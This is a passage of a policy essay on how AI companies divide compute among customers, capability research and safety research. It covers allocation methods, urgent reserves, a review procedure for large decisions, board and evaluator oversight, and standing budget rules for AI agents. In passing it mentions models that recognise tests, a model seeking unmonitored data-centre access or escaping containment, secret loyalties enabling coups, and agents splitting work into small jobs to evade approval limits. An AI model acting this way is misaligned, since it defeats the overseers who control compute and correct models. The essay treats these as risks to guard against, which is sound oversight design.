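But managers need some discretion because the right share changes. A safety team may need many chips before a major release and far fewer while it designs its next experiments. If a company with OpenAI's budget had to give its safety team 5 percent of its compute and the team could use only 3 percent well, the other 2 percent would cost $1 billion a year. Fast growth makes this worse. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a constant share provides 16 times as much compute after two years, and the team may not find enough good experiments to use it.

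A company could avoid much of this waste by letting the safety team lend out chips it doesn't need, as long as the team gets them back on an agreed date. The quarterly report should list these loans separately. Otherwise, managers could press the team to lend its chips every week and still claim to have met the floor. The team could also use spare compute to run outside researchers' experiments, which the AI Futures Project's option of donating compute would allow.

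Relabelling is harder to prevent, and managers have more to gain from it as the minimum rises. They may also treat the minimum as a target and refuse the team anything above it. If managers have full discretion, nobody gains much by relabelling, but outsiders have no promise to hold the company to.

These problems are smaller with a floor of around 5 percent than with one of 25 percent. A company could adopt the smaller floor on its own and lose little ground to competitors, since Gan estimates that each percentage point taken from capability research delays the endpoint by only about three days. The larger floor would need much better evidence that safety researchers can use the compute. Combined with a 70 percent customer floor, it would also put any company that adopted it alone far behind its rivals. Those shares could last only if a law or an agreement bound all the companies.

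## Ways of dividing compute among competing projects

After a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, it still has to choose between individual projects. Executives can rank the projects, a scheduler can give every team a share, teams can bid with internal money, or experts can review written proposals.

Suppose a data centre opens early and 10,000 connected chips are available for a month. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, worth $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Three teams ask for all the chips. The capability team has a large experiment that needs all 10,000 for the whole month. The product team wants to serve more customers and can use any number of chips. The safety team wants to test a new way of monitoring models. It could run its most important tests with 3,000 chips, but it asked for 10,000 because the other teams did.

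### Executives rank the projects

Teams describe their projects, a few executives rank them, and the company allocates chips from the top of the list down until none are left. OpenAI's research leaders divide the company's research compute roughly this way.

Ranking projects lets a company concentrate its compute. If ten projects each need 10,000 chips and the company has 30,000, an equal split gives each project 3,000 and none can run, while a ranking lets three run. David Luan worked at OpenAI and then helped lead AI research at Google. According to Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a summary of an interview with him, he blamed an internal system called the Brain Credit Marketplace for Google's slowness in building large language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. This is one person's explanation, and the failure probably had several causes.

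Executives often know too little to rank projects well. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) argue that setting quotas by hand works for small, uniform systems. In large, varied systems, the operator needs too much information, and some clusters end up overcrowded while others have spare capacity.

Most of that information comes from the teams, which have reasons to exaggerate. All three teams in the example say they need 10,000 chips, but only the capability team is right. Executives who can't tell which claims are true may favour whoever argues best. They can do better by asking each team what it would do with 3,000, 7,000 and 10,000 chips. They would then see that they can either give all 10,000 chips to the capability team's experiment or give 7,000 to the product team and 3,000 to the safety team.

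A project's rank may also depend on its sponsor's standing, although even a researcher as prominent as Noam Shazeer lost compute to another project at Google. The US Department of Energy (DOE) makes sponsorship an open part of the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), one of its programmes for allocating supercomputer time. Applicants name the official who sponsors their work, and projects without input from the sponsor's programme "will not be competitive", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. Researchers still have to lobby under this system, but they all know whose support they need.

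### Quotas and fair shares

Managers can instead give each team a quota or a weight and let scheduling software allocate the chips. The software gives the next free chips to whichever team is furthest below its share, and lends out whatever a team doesn't use. If one of three equal teams wants only 2,000 of 10,000 chips, the other two get 4,000 each. Computer scientists call this max-min fairness.

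Jobs usually need several resources at once, such as processors and memory, in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for dividing these resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of, and the scheduler keeps these fractions equal across users.

In the paper's example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's dominant resource is processors, at 1/3 per task. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, their shares of their dominant resources are equal when 2x/9 = y/3. The processors run out when x + 3y = 9. Both equations hold when A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2.

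| User | Tasks | Processors | Memory | Share of dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 of 9 | 12 of 18 GB | 2/3 |
| B | 2 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 18 GB | 2/3 |

If each user got half of everything, A could run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, so both do better under the rule. Users also don't gain by exaggerating their needs. If A claimed to need 2 processors per task, for example, the same calculation would give it only 2.25 tasks. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) lists resistance to this kind of manipulation among the rule's main advantages, along with a guaranteed minimum for every user.

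Under this rule, teams can still manipulate their allocation by lobbying for a higher weight, or by registering one project as two and collecting two shares.

The theory also assumes that users need resources in fixed proportions, as Parkes, Procaccia and Shah note in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, so a user with half the resources gets half the work done. But a large training experiment can't do any work until it has enough chips to start. In the example, an equal split gives each team 3,333 chips, which is too few for the capability team to start. The scheduler then lends that team's chips to the other two teams, which get 5,000 each. The experiment won't run as long as those teams have jobs waiting, even though nobody has rejected it.

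The scheduler could instead give each team all 10,000 chips for ten days at a time. If the cluster stayed available and the experiment could stop and resume, it would finish on day 70 rather than day 30. Schedulers can therefore allocate large blocks, but only if somebody decides that a project should have one.

### Internal prices and auctions

By 2009 Google had tried letting its engineering teams buy and sell computing resources from one another and from the company. It gave them budget dollars, an internal currency, and held auctions that worked as follows:

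1. Google set a starting price for the processors, memory and disk space in each cluster. The price was above cost where a cluster was overused.
2. Each team listed the bundles of resources it would accept and the most it would pay. Teams could also offer resources for sale.
3. Software raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply. A team dropped out when even its cheapest acceptable bundle went above its limit.
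4. When no shortages remained, the winners paid the same price per unit, and each got a complete bundle.

Google held six auctions over several months, and about 100 bidders took part. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and several groups moved to emptier ones. Some large teams sold their places in the most expensive clusters. Others paid a large premium to stay, because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. Stokely and colleagues point out that, without a market, managers would have had to decide who should move without knowing those costs.

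Teams also learned to predict prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the final price fell from 0.9 to 0.1 percent. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, report that the company used its resources much better overall, but they call the results preliminary and give no figure for the improvement.

Some teams entered very low bids, hoping nobody would compete, and others found ways to profit from price differences between auctions. Google responded by designing a budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates.

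The same kind of auction could allocate the 10,000 chips. Suppose the capability team can spend $16 million and wants either all the chips or none. The product team wants all of them at prices up to $1,700 per chip for the month, and 7,000 at higher prices. The safety team now bids for the 3,000 chips it needs. The table shows how many chips each team wants as the price rises, under two possible budgets for the safety team.

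| Price per chip for the month | Capability | Product | Safety, with $4.5 million | Safety, with $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,440 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| $1,550 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| $1,650 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| $1,750 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The safety team's tests are equally valuable whether its budget is $4.5 million or $6 million, but the budget determines whether it gets the chips. With $4.5 million, the safety team drops out first, and the product team gets all the chips at $1,650 each. With $6 million, the safety team is still bidding when the price reaches $1,750 and the product team cuts its demand, so the safety team gets its 3,000 chips.

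A product team can justify a high bid with the revenue it expects. Safety research mainly benefits the rest of the company and the public, and an exploratory project may earn nothing for years. If budgets depend on revenue, product teams will usually outbid both. The company therefore has to set budgets before the auction, which largely determines who gets the compute. The market can still help teams spend those budgets well. For example, a safety team comparing prices may find that it could run more tests on cheaper, older chips.

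A capability team that loses an auction might save its budget for a later month. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, which reports on two working auctions for computing resources, proposes a tax on savings. The tax discourages hoarding but also makes saving for a large run more expensive. Some users of those auctions could not accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the researchers added an option to buy immediately at a higher price.

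A company that spreads its credits thinly over many researchers leaves none of them with enough for a large run. Luan may have seen this at Google. Markets for computing resources have long shown promise in trials but have seen little lasting use. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers revive the idea every few years, but it had not caught on in practice.

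### Peer review

The US Department of Energy uses peer review to allocate most of the time on its largest supercomputers. Up to 60 percent goes through the INCITE programme, which is open to researchers from any country. Another programme, ALCC, gets about 30 percent, and the directors of the computing centres control the remaining 10 percent, according to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*.

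INCITE applicants write up to 15 pages on why their project is important and how they will carry it out. They also list milestones and the computing time each one needs. Panels of scientists judge the project's merit. Staff at the computing centres separately check whether the team's software runs efficiently at the necessary scale and whether the request is reasonable. A committee of managers from the centres chooses among the top-ranked proposals, mainly for their potential impact, and DOE must approve the awards. If the committee can't grant a full request, it can use the milestones to work out how much time would still produce a significant result.

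For 2026, INCITE received 142 proposals and supported 75 projects. It measures time in node-hours, and a node on Frontier, one of the machines, contains four AI chips.

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Hours requested per hour awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 |

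The reviewers considered 88 percent of the proposals good enough to deserve computing time, but about 50 of these got none. Peer review can weed out weak proposals, but the committee still has to make hard choices among strong ones. It accepted 46 percent of new proposals but 19 of the 20 requests to renew an existing project. Weak projects may drop out earlier, because researchers need permission to apply for a renewal, but a team that has won time once is still in a much better position than a newcomer.

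The process is also slow. For the 2027 awards, researchers had to apply by June 15, 2026, and could expect a decision in November and access from February 1. According to INCITE (2025), the review itself takes four months. A panel on this schedule would reach a decision long after the month in the example had ended.

On Frontier, 10,000 chips for a month would be 1.8 million node-hours. INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, so DOE would put a request of this size through the full process. A company could use a faster version, with short proposals and a few reviewers from other teams. The reviewers would probably notice that the safety team needs only 3,000 chips. INCITE requires applicants to show that they can't do the work anywhere else. By that standard, the product team should use other chips, since it doesn't need its chips to be connected to each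 other. The reviewers would then compare the experiment with the safety tests on their merits, so the safety team wouldn't need revenue or a powerful ally.

Applicants can game peer review too. INCITE publishes its reviewers' questions in advance and asks applicants to suggest reviewers. Teams may also request more than they need because they expect a cut. Senior reviewers may prefer established people and methods, and inside a company they may want the same chips for themselves. INCITE partly corrects for reputation by reserving 10 percent of its computing time for researchers less than ten years past their doctorate, who received 16 percent in 2026.

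### Matching the method to the decision

Fair shares suit everyday experiments, which are numerous, small and easy to interrupt. Internal prices work best when teams can choose between several kinds of chips, locations or dates and know better than their managers how a change would affect their work. Google's experiment supports this use of prices, but it isn't evidence that a company can use a market to decide how much safety research it needs.

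Peer review is worth the effort for large research projects that a company can plan months ahead, especially when executives can't judge the science. Executives should make the decision when a project needs one large block of compute and granting it means refusing several other projects, because they are responsible for the whole company's results and no formula can compare a training experiment with a safety test.

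Executives should decide how to allocate the 10,000 chips after a technical review of a day or two to establish how many chips each team can actually use. They would then decide whether the experiment is worth more than the combined value of the product team's use of 7,000 chips and the safety team's use of 3,000. If it isn't, they don't need an auction, because the two teams' shares add up to the whole cluster.

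### A reserve for urgent requests

All of these methods work badly for urgent requests, such as one from a safety team that has found a fault in a model customers are already using. Without a reserve, managers have to take chips from another project.

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 chips in reserve and uses them for interruptible jobs worth $1.50 per chip-hour, when its regular jobs would be worth $2. The reserve then costs $360,000 a month. Suppose also that, without the reserve, an urgent request would stop a 10,000-chip run for three days and waste $1.44 million. The reserve pays for itself if it prevents one such interruption every four months.

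In 2020, DOE used ALCC time to respond to an emergency, giving 2.3 million node-hours on the Summit supercomputer to 21 projects of a COVID-19 research consortium (Parete-Koon, 2021).

The directors' 10 percent lets researchers try out new ideas and collect the performance data they need for a full proposal. They can apply at any time, and most awards are small. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, these small awards are typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours, according to a presentation by Budiardja. That is less than 3 percent of the median INCITE award on the same machine. A company could similarly let a team test an idea on 100 chips before it asks for 10,000.

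A compute reserve gives teams a reason to call every request urgent, and executives may use it to favour projects that lost in the normal process. Small awards with fixed end dates limit both problems.

Companies can refill a reserve by taking back compute that teams don't use. ALCC removes 25 percent of a project's unused balance if it has used less than a tenth of its allocation by November 1, 2026, according to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. A project that had used 80,000 of 1 million node-hours would lose 230,000. If it had still used less than a quarter of its allocation by March 1, it would lose half of what remained. Projects can ask for an exemption, which matters for a team that has good reason to do most of its work late in the year. The rule also gives teams a reason to run pointless jobs to protect their hours, so a company that copies it should check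 what the jobs produced as well as how many chip-hours they used.

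## A procedure for the largest decisions

With a reserve, a company can meet an urgent request for 1,000 chips without reopening its budget. A reserve doesn't help managers decide whether to sign a ten-year lease, start a frontier training run or move a tenth of the company's compute from one use to another. A company makes only a few such decisions a year, so it can afford to spend a week or two on each. A procedure for them could have seven steps:

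1. A written rule determines which decisions get extra review.
2. The sponsor writes a proposal that names what the company would give up.
3. Several people estimate the main effects separately, in writing.
4. They score each consideration before anyone gives an overall opinion.
5. The group imagines that the plan has failed and explains why.
6. One named person decides by a deadline, and everyone knows what happens if they don't.
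7. The company records any dissent and sets a date to review the decision.

Psychologists have studied steps 3 to 5, though mostly one at a time and outside AI companies. The argument for the other steps comes from case studies and from the incentives people in a company have.

### Which decisions qualify

The company should write the rule before any particular project is at stake. Otherwise, the people who most want to avoid a review will decide whether one is necessary. A decision could qualify if it meets any one of these conditions:

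- It moves at least 5 percent of the company's compute for four weeks, or an equivalent amount over a different period.
- It commits the company to spending as much under a contract that it can't cancel within 90 days.
- It could seriously harm people outside the company, however little compute it uses.

Five percent of compute for four weeks is 0.4 percent of a year's compute, or about $190 million at a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute. A manager could evade the limit by splitting an 8 percent transfer into two of 4 percent, so the company should add up all transfers to the same project within a quarter. Whether a decision could cause outside harm is a matter of judgement, and a sponsor in a hurry has a reason to judge that it couldn't. The head of safety, or any two senior researchers, should therefore also be able to start a review.

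The proposal can be two pages long. It gives the number and type of chips, the dates, and the project that would lose the chips. The head of that project should write the part about the loss, because the sponsor has a reason to play it down. The proposal should also include at least two alternatives, one of them a smaller version of the plan, so that the company, like Eisenhardt's fast firms, has another option ready if the first one fails. The sponsor also names a finding that would make them withdraw the request.

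### Estimates before discussion

About five people who know the subject then estimate a few quantities, such as how long the transfer would delay the other project. They write down their answers before discussing them, so that the first or most senior speaker can't influence the rest.

Suppose each person's estimate of the delay is typically off by 20 days. If the five errors are independent, the average of the estimates is typically off by only 20/√5, or about 9 days. If the five have talked beforehand and their errors now have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is

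20 × √(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 15.5 days.

With that correlation, even a hundred people could not reduce the error below 14 days. Writing separately doesn't remove an error that everybody shares, such as one that comes from relying on the same optimistic schedule.

Experts often disagree more than their managers expect. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that when organisations compare the judgements of professionals who do the same job, those judgements often differ by 50 percent or more. A company that asks only one expert will not see this variation.

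### Scores before an overall judgement

Kahneman and his co-authors propose the Mediating Assessments Protocol. The group chooses a handful of considerations in advance and scores each one on its own evidence. It discusses the decision as a whole only after completing all the scores. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

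In the main example, a board is considering whether to buy another company. The staff who investigated the purchase end each chapter of their report by rating how strongly its evidence supports the deal, regardless of how important the topic is. The directors go through the chapters in order, first individually and then together, and accept or change each rating. They don't discuss the deal as a whole until they can see all the ratings side by side. An attractive story about the purchase is then less likely to affect how they judge, say, the other company's hidden debts.

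The protocol doesn't combine the scores into a total. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights because executives reject mechanical decisions and one consideration may change the importance of another. They recommend assessing make-or-break questions first. For example, if a safety team can't use any more chips, the value of its research doesn't affect the decision.

The evidence for this approach comes mainly from hiring. In 1956, Kahneman, then an officer in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' general impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted a recruit's later performance better than the general impressions had. Interviewers' intuitive judgements were also useful if they made them after scoring the traits, and combining these judgements with the average score predicted performance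 best.

Later research supports structured interviews, in which interviewers rate set traits in a standard way. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squared, these figures mean that structured interviews account for about 18 percent of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4 percent. Both correlations are lower than the 0.51 and 0.38 that researchers had accepted since 1998, but the gap between them is larger.

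The correlation for structured interviews varies widely between workplaces. By the same estimates, it falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, where structured interviews are no better than the average unstructured interview.

Choosing a training run also differs from choosing an employee. A company hires many people for similar jobs and sees how they perform. It starts few large runs, each unlike the last, and never finds out what the rejected option would have achieved. In Kahneman and colleagues' article, the only direct evidence on strategic decisions comes from one venture capital firm. Its members said the protocol saved time and led to a better choice in several cases, but Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

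### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in 2007. A leader explains the plan to the team and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to improve the plan.

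Collins writes in *The premortem* that the academic literature on premortems is thin. Klein cited a single experiment, from 1989, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it. Klein described them as better at identifying the correct reasons, but the researchers had not assessed the quality of the reasons.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes, did assess quality. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used then scored its work. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed, and they proposed more effective changes. They were also better at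 finding dangers the real project's planners had missed.

Some evidence suggests that premortems improve a plan's results as well as the list of reasons it might fail. In a 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, Peabody had 52 army cadets do six timed field exercises in teams. When teams used a premortem, they committed fewer fouls than when they used the standard military method, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. Peabody also compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. The number of reasons people gave did not differ significantly in an experiment with 72 people, but premortems produced more in another with 82.

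Most other studies measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, a premortem of a plan for a flu lockdown reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach and found an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. But lower confidence helps only people who were overconfident, and the students had little at stake. In another experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in groups rather than alone made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

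*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest test, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, but had the side effect of leading them to blame possible failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Participants were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

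Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, recommended premortems as a best practice after reviewing 39 of them held over almost eight years at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. But practitioners already use the method, so they are not neutral judges of it.

A premortem is still worthwhile for a large compute decision, because it takes less than an hour and could prevent an expensive mistake. To guard against the problem that Gandhi and colleagues found, somebody should respond to each cause of failure by proposing a change to the plan or naming a warning sign and the person who will watch for it. An entry such as "A rival released a better model" isn't useful until the group has agreed what the company would do next.

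### A decider, a deadline and a record

One named person should make the decision, because a committee that needs unanimity gives each member a veto, and one that votes lets each member blame the majority later. The decider should be neither the sponsor nor the head of the project that would lose the chips, so it will often be the chief executive or a deputy.

A deadline stops opponents from winning by asking for more studies only if a default decision takes effect when it passes. The default should be the option that is easier to undo if it turns out to be wrong. For example, testers who want chips to examine a model before its release should get them unless the decider refuses in time, while a run that may create a dangerous model should wait unless the decider approves it. Always keeping the present allocation by default would favour whichever team already had the chips.

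Anyone who disagrees should write a short dissent and predict what will happen. "This will delay the run by a month rather than two weeks" is more useful than "I have concerns", because the company can check it later and learn whose judgement to trust. The dissent should go to someone above the person making the decision. A duty to report objections might have made it harder to overrule the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch.

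The decider also sets a review date. Someone other than the sponsor or the decider should do the review, since both may be as reluctant as Staw's students to give up on their own choice. The reviewer compares the results with the original estimates and asks whether the company would make the same choice today.

### Who can overrule the decider

A company could let its head of safety veto a large allocation. The AI Futures Project suggests a related emergency power, under which a named person responds to evidence that a model is misaligned and can withdraw it from internal use. A veto is quick and makes one person clearly responsible, but a head of safety who can stop a training run may still be unable to get 5,000 chips to test whether the run is dangerous. The veto should therefore come with access to a reserve of compute.

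A chief executive can also dismiss a head of safety who uses the veto too often. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the veto to cases of serious harm to outsiders and having it expire after two weeks unless a board committee extends it. The head of safety then has two weeks to persuade the committee.

Requiring several signatures blocks more bad plans, but also more good ones. Suppose each signatory refuses 60 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones.

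| Signatures required | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 73% | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 1% |

These figures assume that everybody checks independently and as carefully as they would alone. If three people each expect the others to find the faults and refuse only 20 percent of bad plans, 51 percent of bad plans pass, which is worse than having one careful person check. When people share responsibility this way, none of them may feel responsible. The company can prevent this by having each person sign for one question only. For example, the finance chief might sign that the company can afford the contract, and the head of security that it can contain the model, so everyone would know who approved the containment if the model escaped.

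A board committee has more independence than an employee, but it meets less often and depends on managers for information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. This gives it only indirect influence over compute, because OpenAI has already used the chips to train the model by the time the committee can block its release. The committee would have more say if it reviewed large training runs before they began. OpenAI's November 2026 rules allow for a board committee to oversee the safety reviews of models in development.

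Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from day-to-day decisions. The directors it elects can question a compute budget or replace the chief executive, which might settle a year-long conflict but is too slow for a six-week transfer of chips. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, doesn't solve this problem either. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the new version had dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. The policy therefore doesn't oblige the company to take compute from a training run when rivals are close, although Anthropic chose to postpone one in November.

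Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, internal councils review the company's response when one of its models approaches a dangerous level of capability. Google allocates compute separately. The councils would have more influence over compute if Google had to submit every large transfer to them before it took effect, including Sergey Brin's interventions.

Outside evaluators can check whether the company carried out its decision. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators see only public information. With more access, they can question the company or run tests, as METR did for a report on risks at several developers. With employee-level access, they can look at internal systems, and evaluators who work inside the company can also notice things nobody wrote down. At the highest level, they measure the use of compute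 directly. To check a transfer of chips, an evaluator needs at least employee-level access, because otherwise the company could choose which records to show.

A sensible combination for most companies is a temporary veto for the head of safety, an appeal to a board committee, and evaluators who report to that committee as well as to managers. The committee can then check what executives tell it.

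### Secret control of compute

Giving the decision to one person saves time but concentrates control. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that such concentration could eventually threaten whole countries. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could do much of their work, and if those systems obeyed only an organisation's leaders, few people would be left to refuse. An insider could also give widely used systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. Forethought, which published the report, thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the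 most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

Suppose a company has a million chips, each able to run ten AI workers at a time. A secret project using 1 percent of the chips would have 100,000 AI workers, perhaps more than the company's entire human staff. Yet it would hardly show in the company's accounts, because the split of compute between customers and research is uncertain by several percentage points.

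Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

A company could apply the same reasoning to its chips by listing every job that uses more than 0.1 percent of its compute, along with the job's size, owner and general purpose. At least two people who don't report to the project's leader would see the list. The board committee and outside evaluators would also see it, since the chief executive could be the person misusing the chips. Managers could keep a project's methods secret but not its existence.

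Safety projects should be on the list too. Companies increasingly put their most sensitive models in restricted clusters, which makes theft harder but leaves fewer employees who could notice misuse. Nobody knows how likely an AI-enabled coup is, because there has never been one, but a company that reports its compute shares already has most of the records it needs for this precaution.

### Emergencies

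A two-week procedure is too slow if a model is attacking somebody's computers. A company also needs an on-call manager who can stop any job immediately and move a limited number of chips without approval. If the limit is 5 percent of compute for 72 hours, one emergency can use at most 0.04 percent of the year's compute, or about $20 million at a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute.

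The power to stop jobs should be broader than the power to start them. A mistaken stop usually loses some chip-hours, whereas a new job started in a hurry could make things worse. The manager writes a short explanation within a day, and somebody else reviews it within a week. The chips go back automatically after 72 hours unless the usual decision-maker extends the transfer.

Managers may start to call ordinary shortages emergencies. A simple defence is to count the emergencies they declare. If they declare more than three in a quarter, the board committee should ask whether the definition is too loose or the reserve is too small.

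Contingency plans also make emergency decisions easier. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies prepare for events such as catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. It adds that they may need internal rules strong enough to ensure people follow the plan. A plan should specify which jobs stop first, who gets the freed chips for the investigation, and what must be true before the jobs restart.

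### Standing rules for AI agents

People can't approve every job that AI agents start. If 1,000 agents each started ten jobs an hour and a person took two minutes to check each job, the company would need 333 people checking jobs at all times. The company has to set limits in advance instead.

The most important limit is a budget that includes the work an agent delegates to other agents. Suppose each agent may use 500 chip-hours a day, and every new agent gets its own budget. One agent could start ten others, and each of those could start ten more. Together, the 111 agents could use 55,500 chip-hours a day. If they all share the first agent's budget, the limit stays at 500.

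A short set of standing rules could cover most cases:

- Every agent's budget belongs to a named employee, who answers for what the agent does with it.
- Software outside the agent's control stops its jobs when the budget runs out.
- Agents can't lend compute to one another or change the records of what they used.
- A job above a set size waits for a person, and small jobs with the same purpose count as one.

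The rule about purpose matters because agents could otherwise carry out a large project through thousands of small jobs, none of which needs approval. No single agent would have to intend this. The limits also restrict how much compute an agent can misuse, but an agent needs very few chips to attack another company's computers. Organisations therefore also need to restrict what agents can access.

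### Moving 15 percent of compute to safety work

Suppose an AI company has 400,000 chips and in three weeks will begin a training run that uses 160,000 of them for 120 days. The head of safety research suspects that the new training method makes models better at recognising tests. She asks for 60,000 of the run's chips, or 15 percent of the company's compute, for the first six weeks.

The request is for 60.5 million chip-hours, worth $121 million at $2 each, so it easily meets the size condition. She writes the proposal in two days, and the head of the training run adds what the company would give up. If the run can start on 100,000 chips and expand later, it will finish 16 days late. The company would lose about $10 million of profit for each day the release is delayed, or $158 million. The run would also occupy its chips for the extra days, displacing other work worth $121 million. The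 total cost is about $280 million.

The proposal includes three alternatives: postponing the whole run, taking the chips from customers, and moving only 20,000 chips. The head of safety writes that she will withdraw her request if a first week of experiments shows no difference between the old and new methods.

Five people then estimate the probability that the work will find a problem serious enough to change how the company trains the model. They write down 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 percent. At the middle estimate, the transfer is worthwhile if finding such a problem early is worth more than about $1.9 billion to the company and everyone else combined. The threshold is $5.6 billion at the lowest estimate and $0.7 billion at the highest. When the people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, they find that they agree about the training method but disagree about whether the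 safety team can get its experiments running in time.

Next, the group scores five considerations, from −3 (strongly against the transfer) to +3 (strongly for it).

| Consideration | Individual scores | Agreed score |
|---|---|---|
| Can the safety team use 60,000 chips well? | −2 to +2 | 0 |
| Would results arrive in time to change the run? | +1 to +3 | +2 |
| Could the suspected problem harm outsiders? | +1 to +3 | +2 |
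| How much would the delay help rivals? | −3 to −1 | −2 |
| Could the company take the chips back early? | +2 to +3 | +3 |

The scores add up to +5, but the group ignores the total. The wide disagreement about whether the team can use the chips matters more, because the chips would be wasted if it can't.

In the premortem, people imagine that two months have passed and the transfer has failed. Several write that the experiments spent weeks waiting for secure computing environments, as many research jobs at OpenAI did in August 2026. Others write that each side claimed ambiguous results as support, or that managers took the chips back when a rival released a new model. In response, the group changes the plan so that the safety team gets 20,000 chips in the first week and the other 40,000 only when its environments are ready. The company will also write down beforehand which result would make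 it change the training method, and only the decider will be able to end the transfer early.

The chief executive approves this version on the eighth working day. If everything is ready after a week, the run will finish 14 days late instead of 16, and the cost will fall to about $250 million. If he had missed the deadline, which was two days away, 20,000 chips would have moved by default, delaying the run by about five days. The procedure does not delay the run, because the run was not due to start yet.

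The head of the training run dissents. He predicts a delay of a month, because changing the number of chips mid-run often causes faults. The board committee gets a copy. Three weeks into the transfer, the head of infrastructure, who took neither side, reviews it with an outside evaluator who has checked the logs. They find that the safety team is using only 36,000 of its 60,000 chips. The company returns the other 24,000 to the run, which reduces the expected delay to about 11 days.

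A different chief executive could reasonably have refused. If a rival were about to release a similar model, each day of delay might lose $50 million rather than $10 million. The staged plan would then cost about $800 million, and at the middle estimate an early discovery would have to be worth more than $5 billion to justify it. The procedure can't settle that disagreement, but it shows which figures the disagreement depends on.

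### Bureaucracy, capture and leaks

If 12 people each spend 15 hours on such a review at $300 an hour, the staff time costs $54,000, or about 0.02 percent of what was at stake in the example. The greater danger is that the procedure spreads to decisions that don't need it. Managers who have been blamed for a mistake tend to add a review, and nobody is rewarded for removing one. A company could set a limit of, say, ten full reviews a year and raise the size condition whenever it exceeds that number. Reviews of possible harm to outsiders should not count towards the limit, or a busy year would leave no room for them.

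Insiders can also bias the procedure in their own favour by choosing the considerations, the reviewers or the figures. Employees often own shares in the company, so even honest reviewers may give too much weight to growth, while safety researchers may exaggerate how much compute they need. Setting the list of considerations before anyone makes a proposal removes one opportunity for bias, and using the median of the estimates rather than the average removes another. If the person who wrote 40 percent in the example had written 100 to help the safety team, the average would have risen from 20 to 32 percent, but the median would have stayed at 15.

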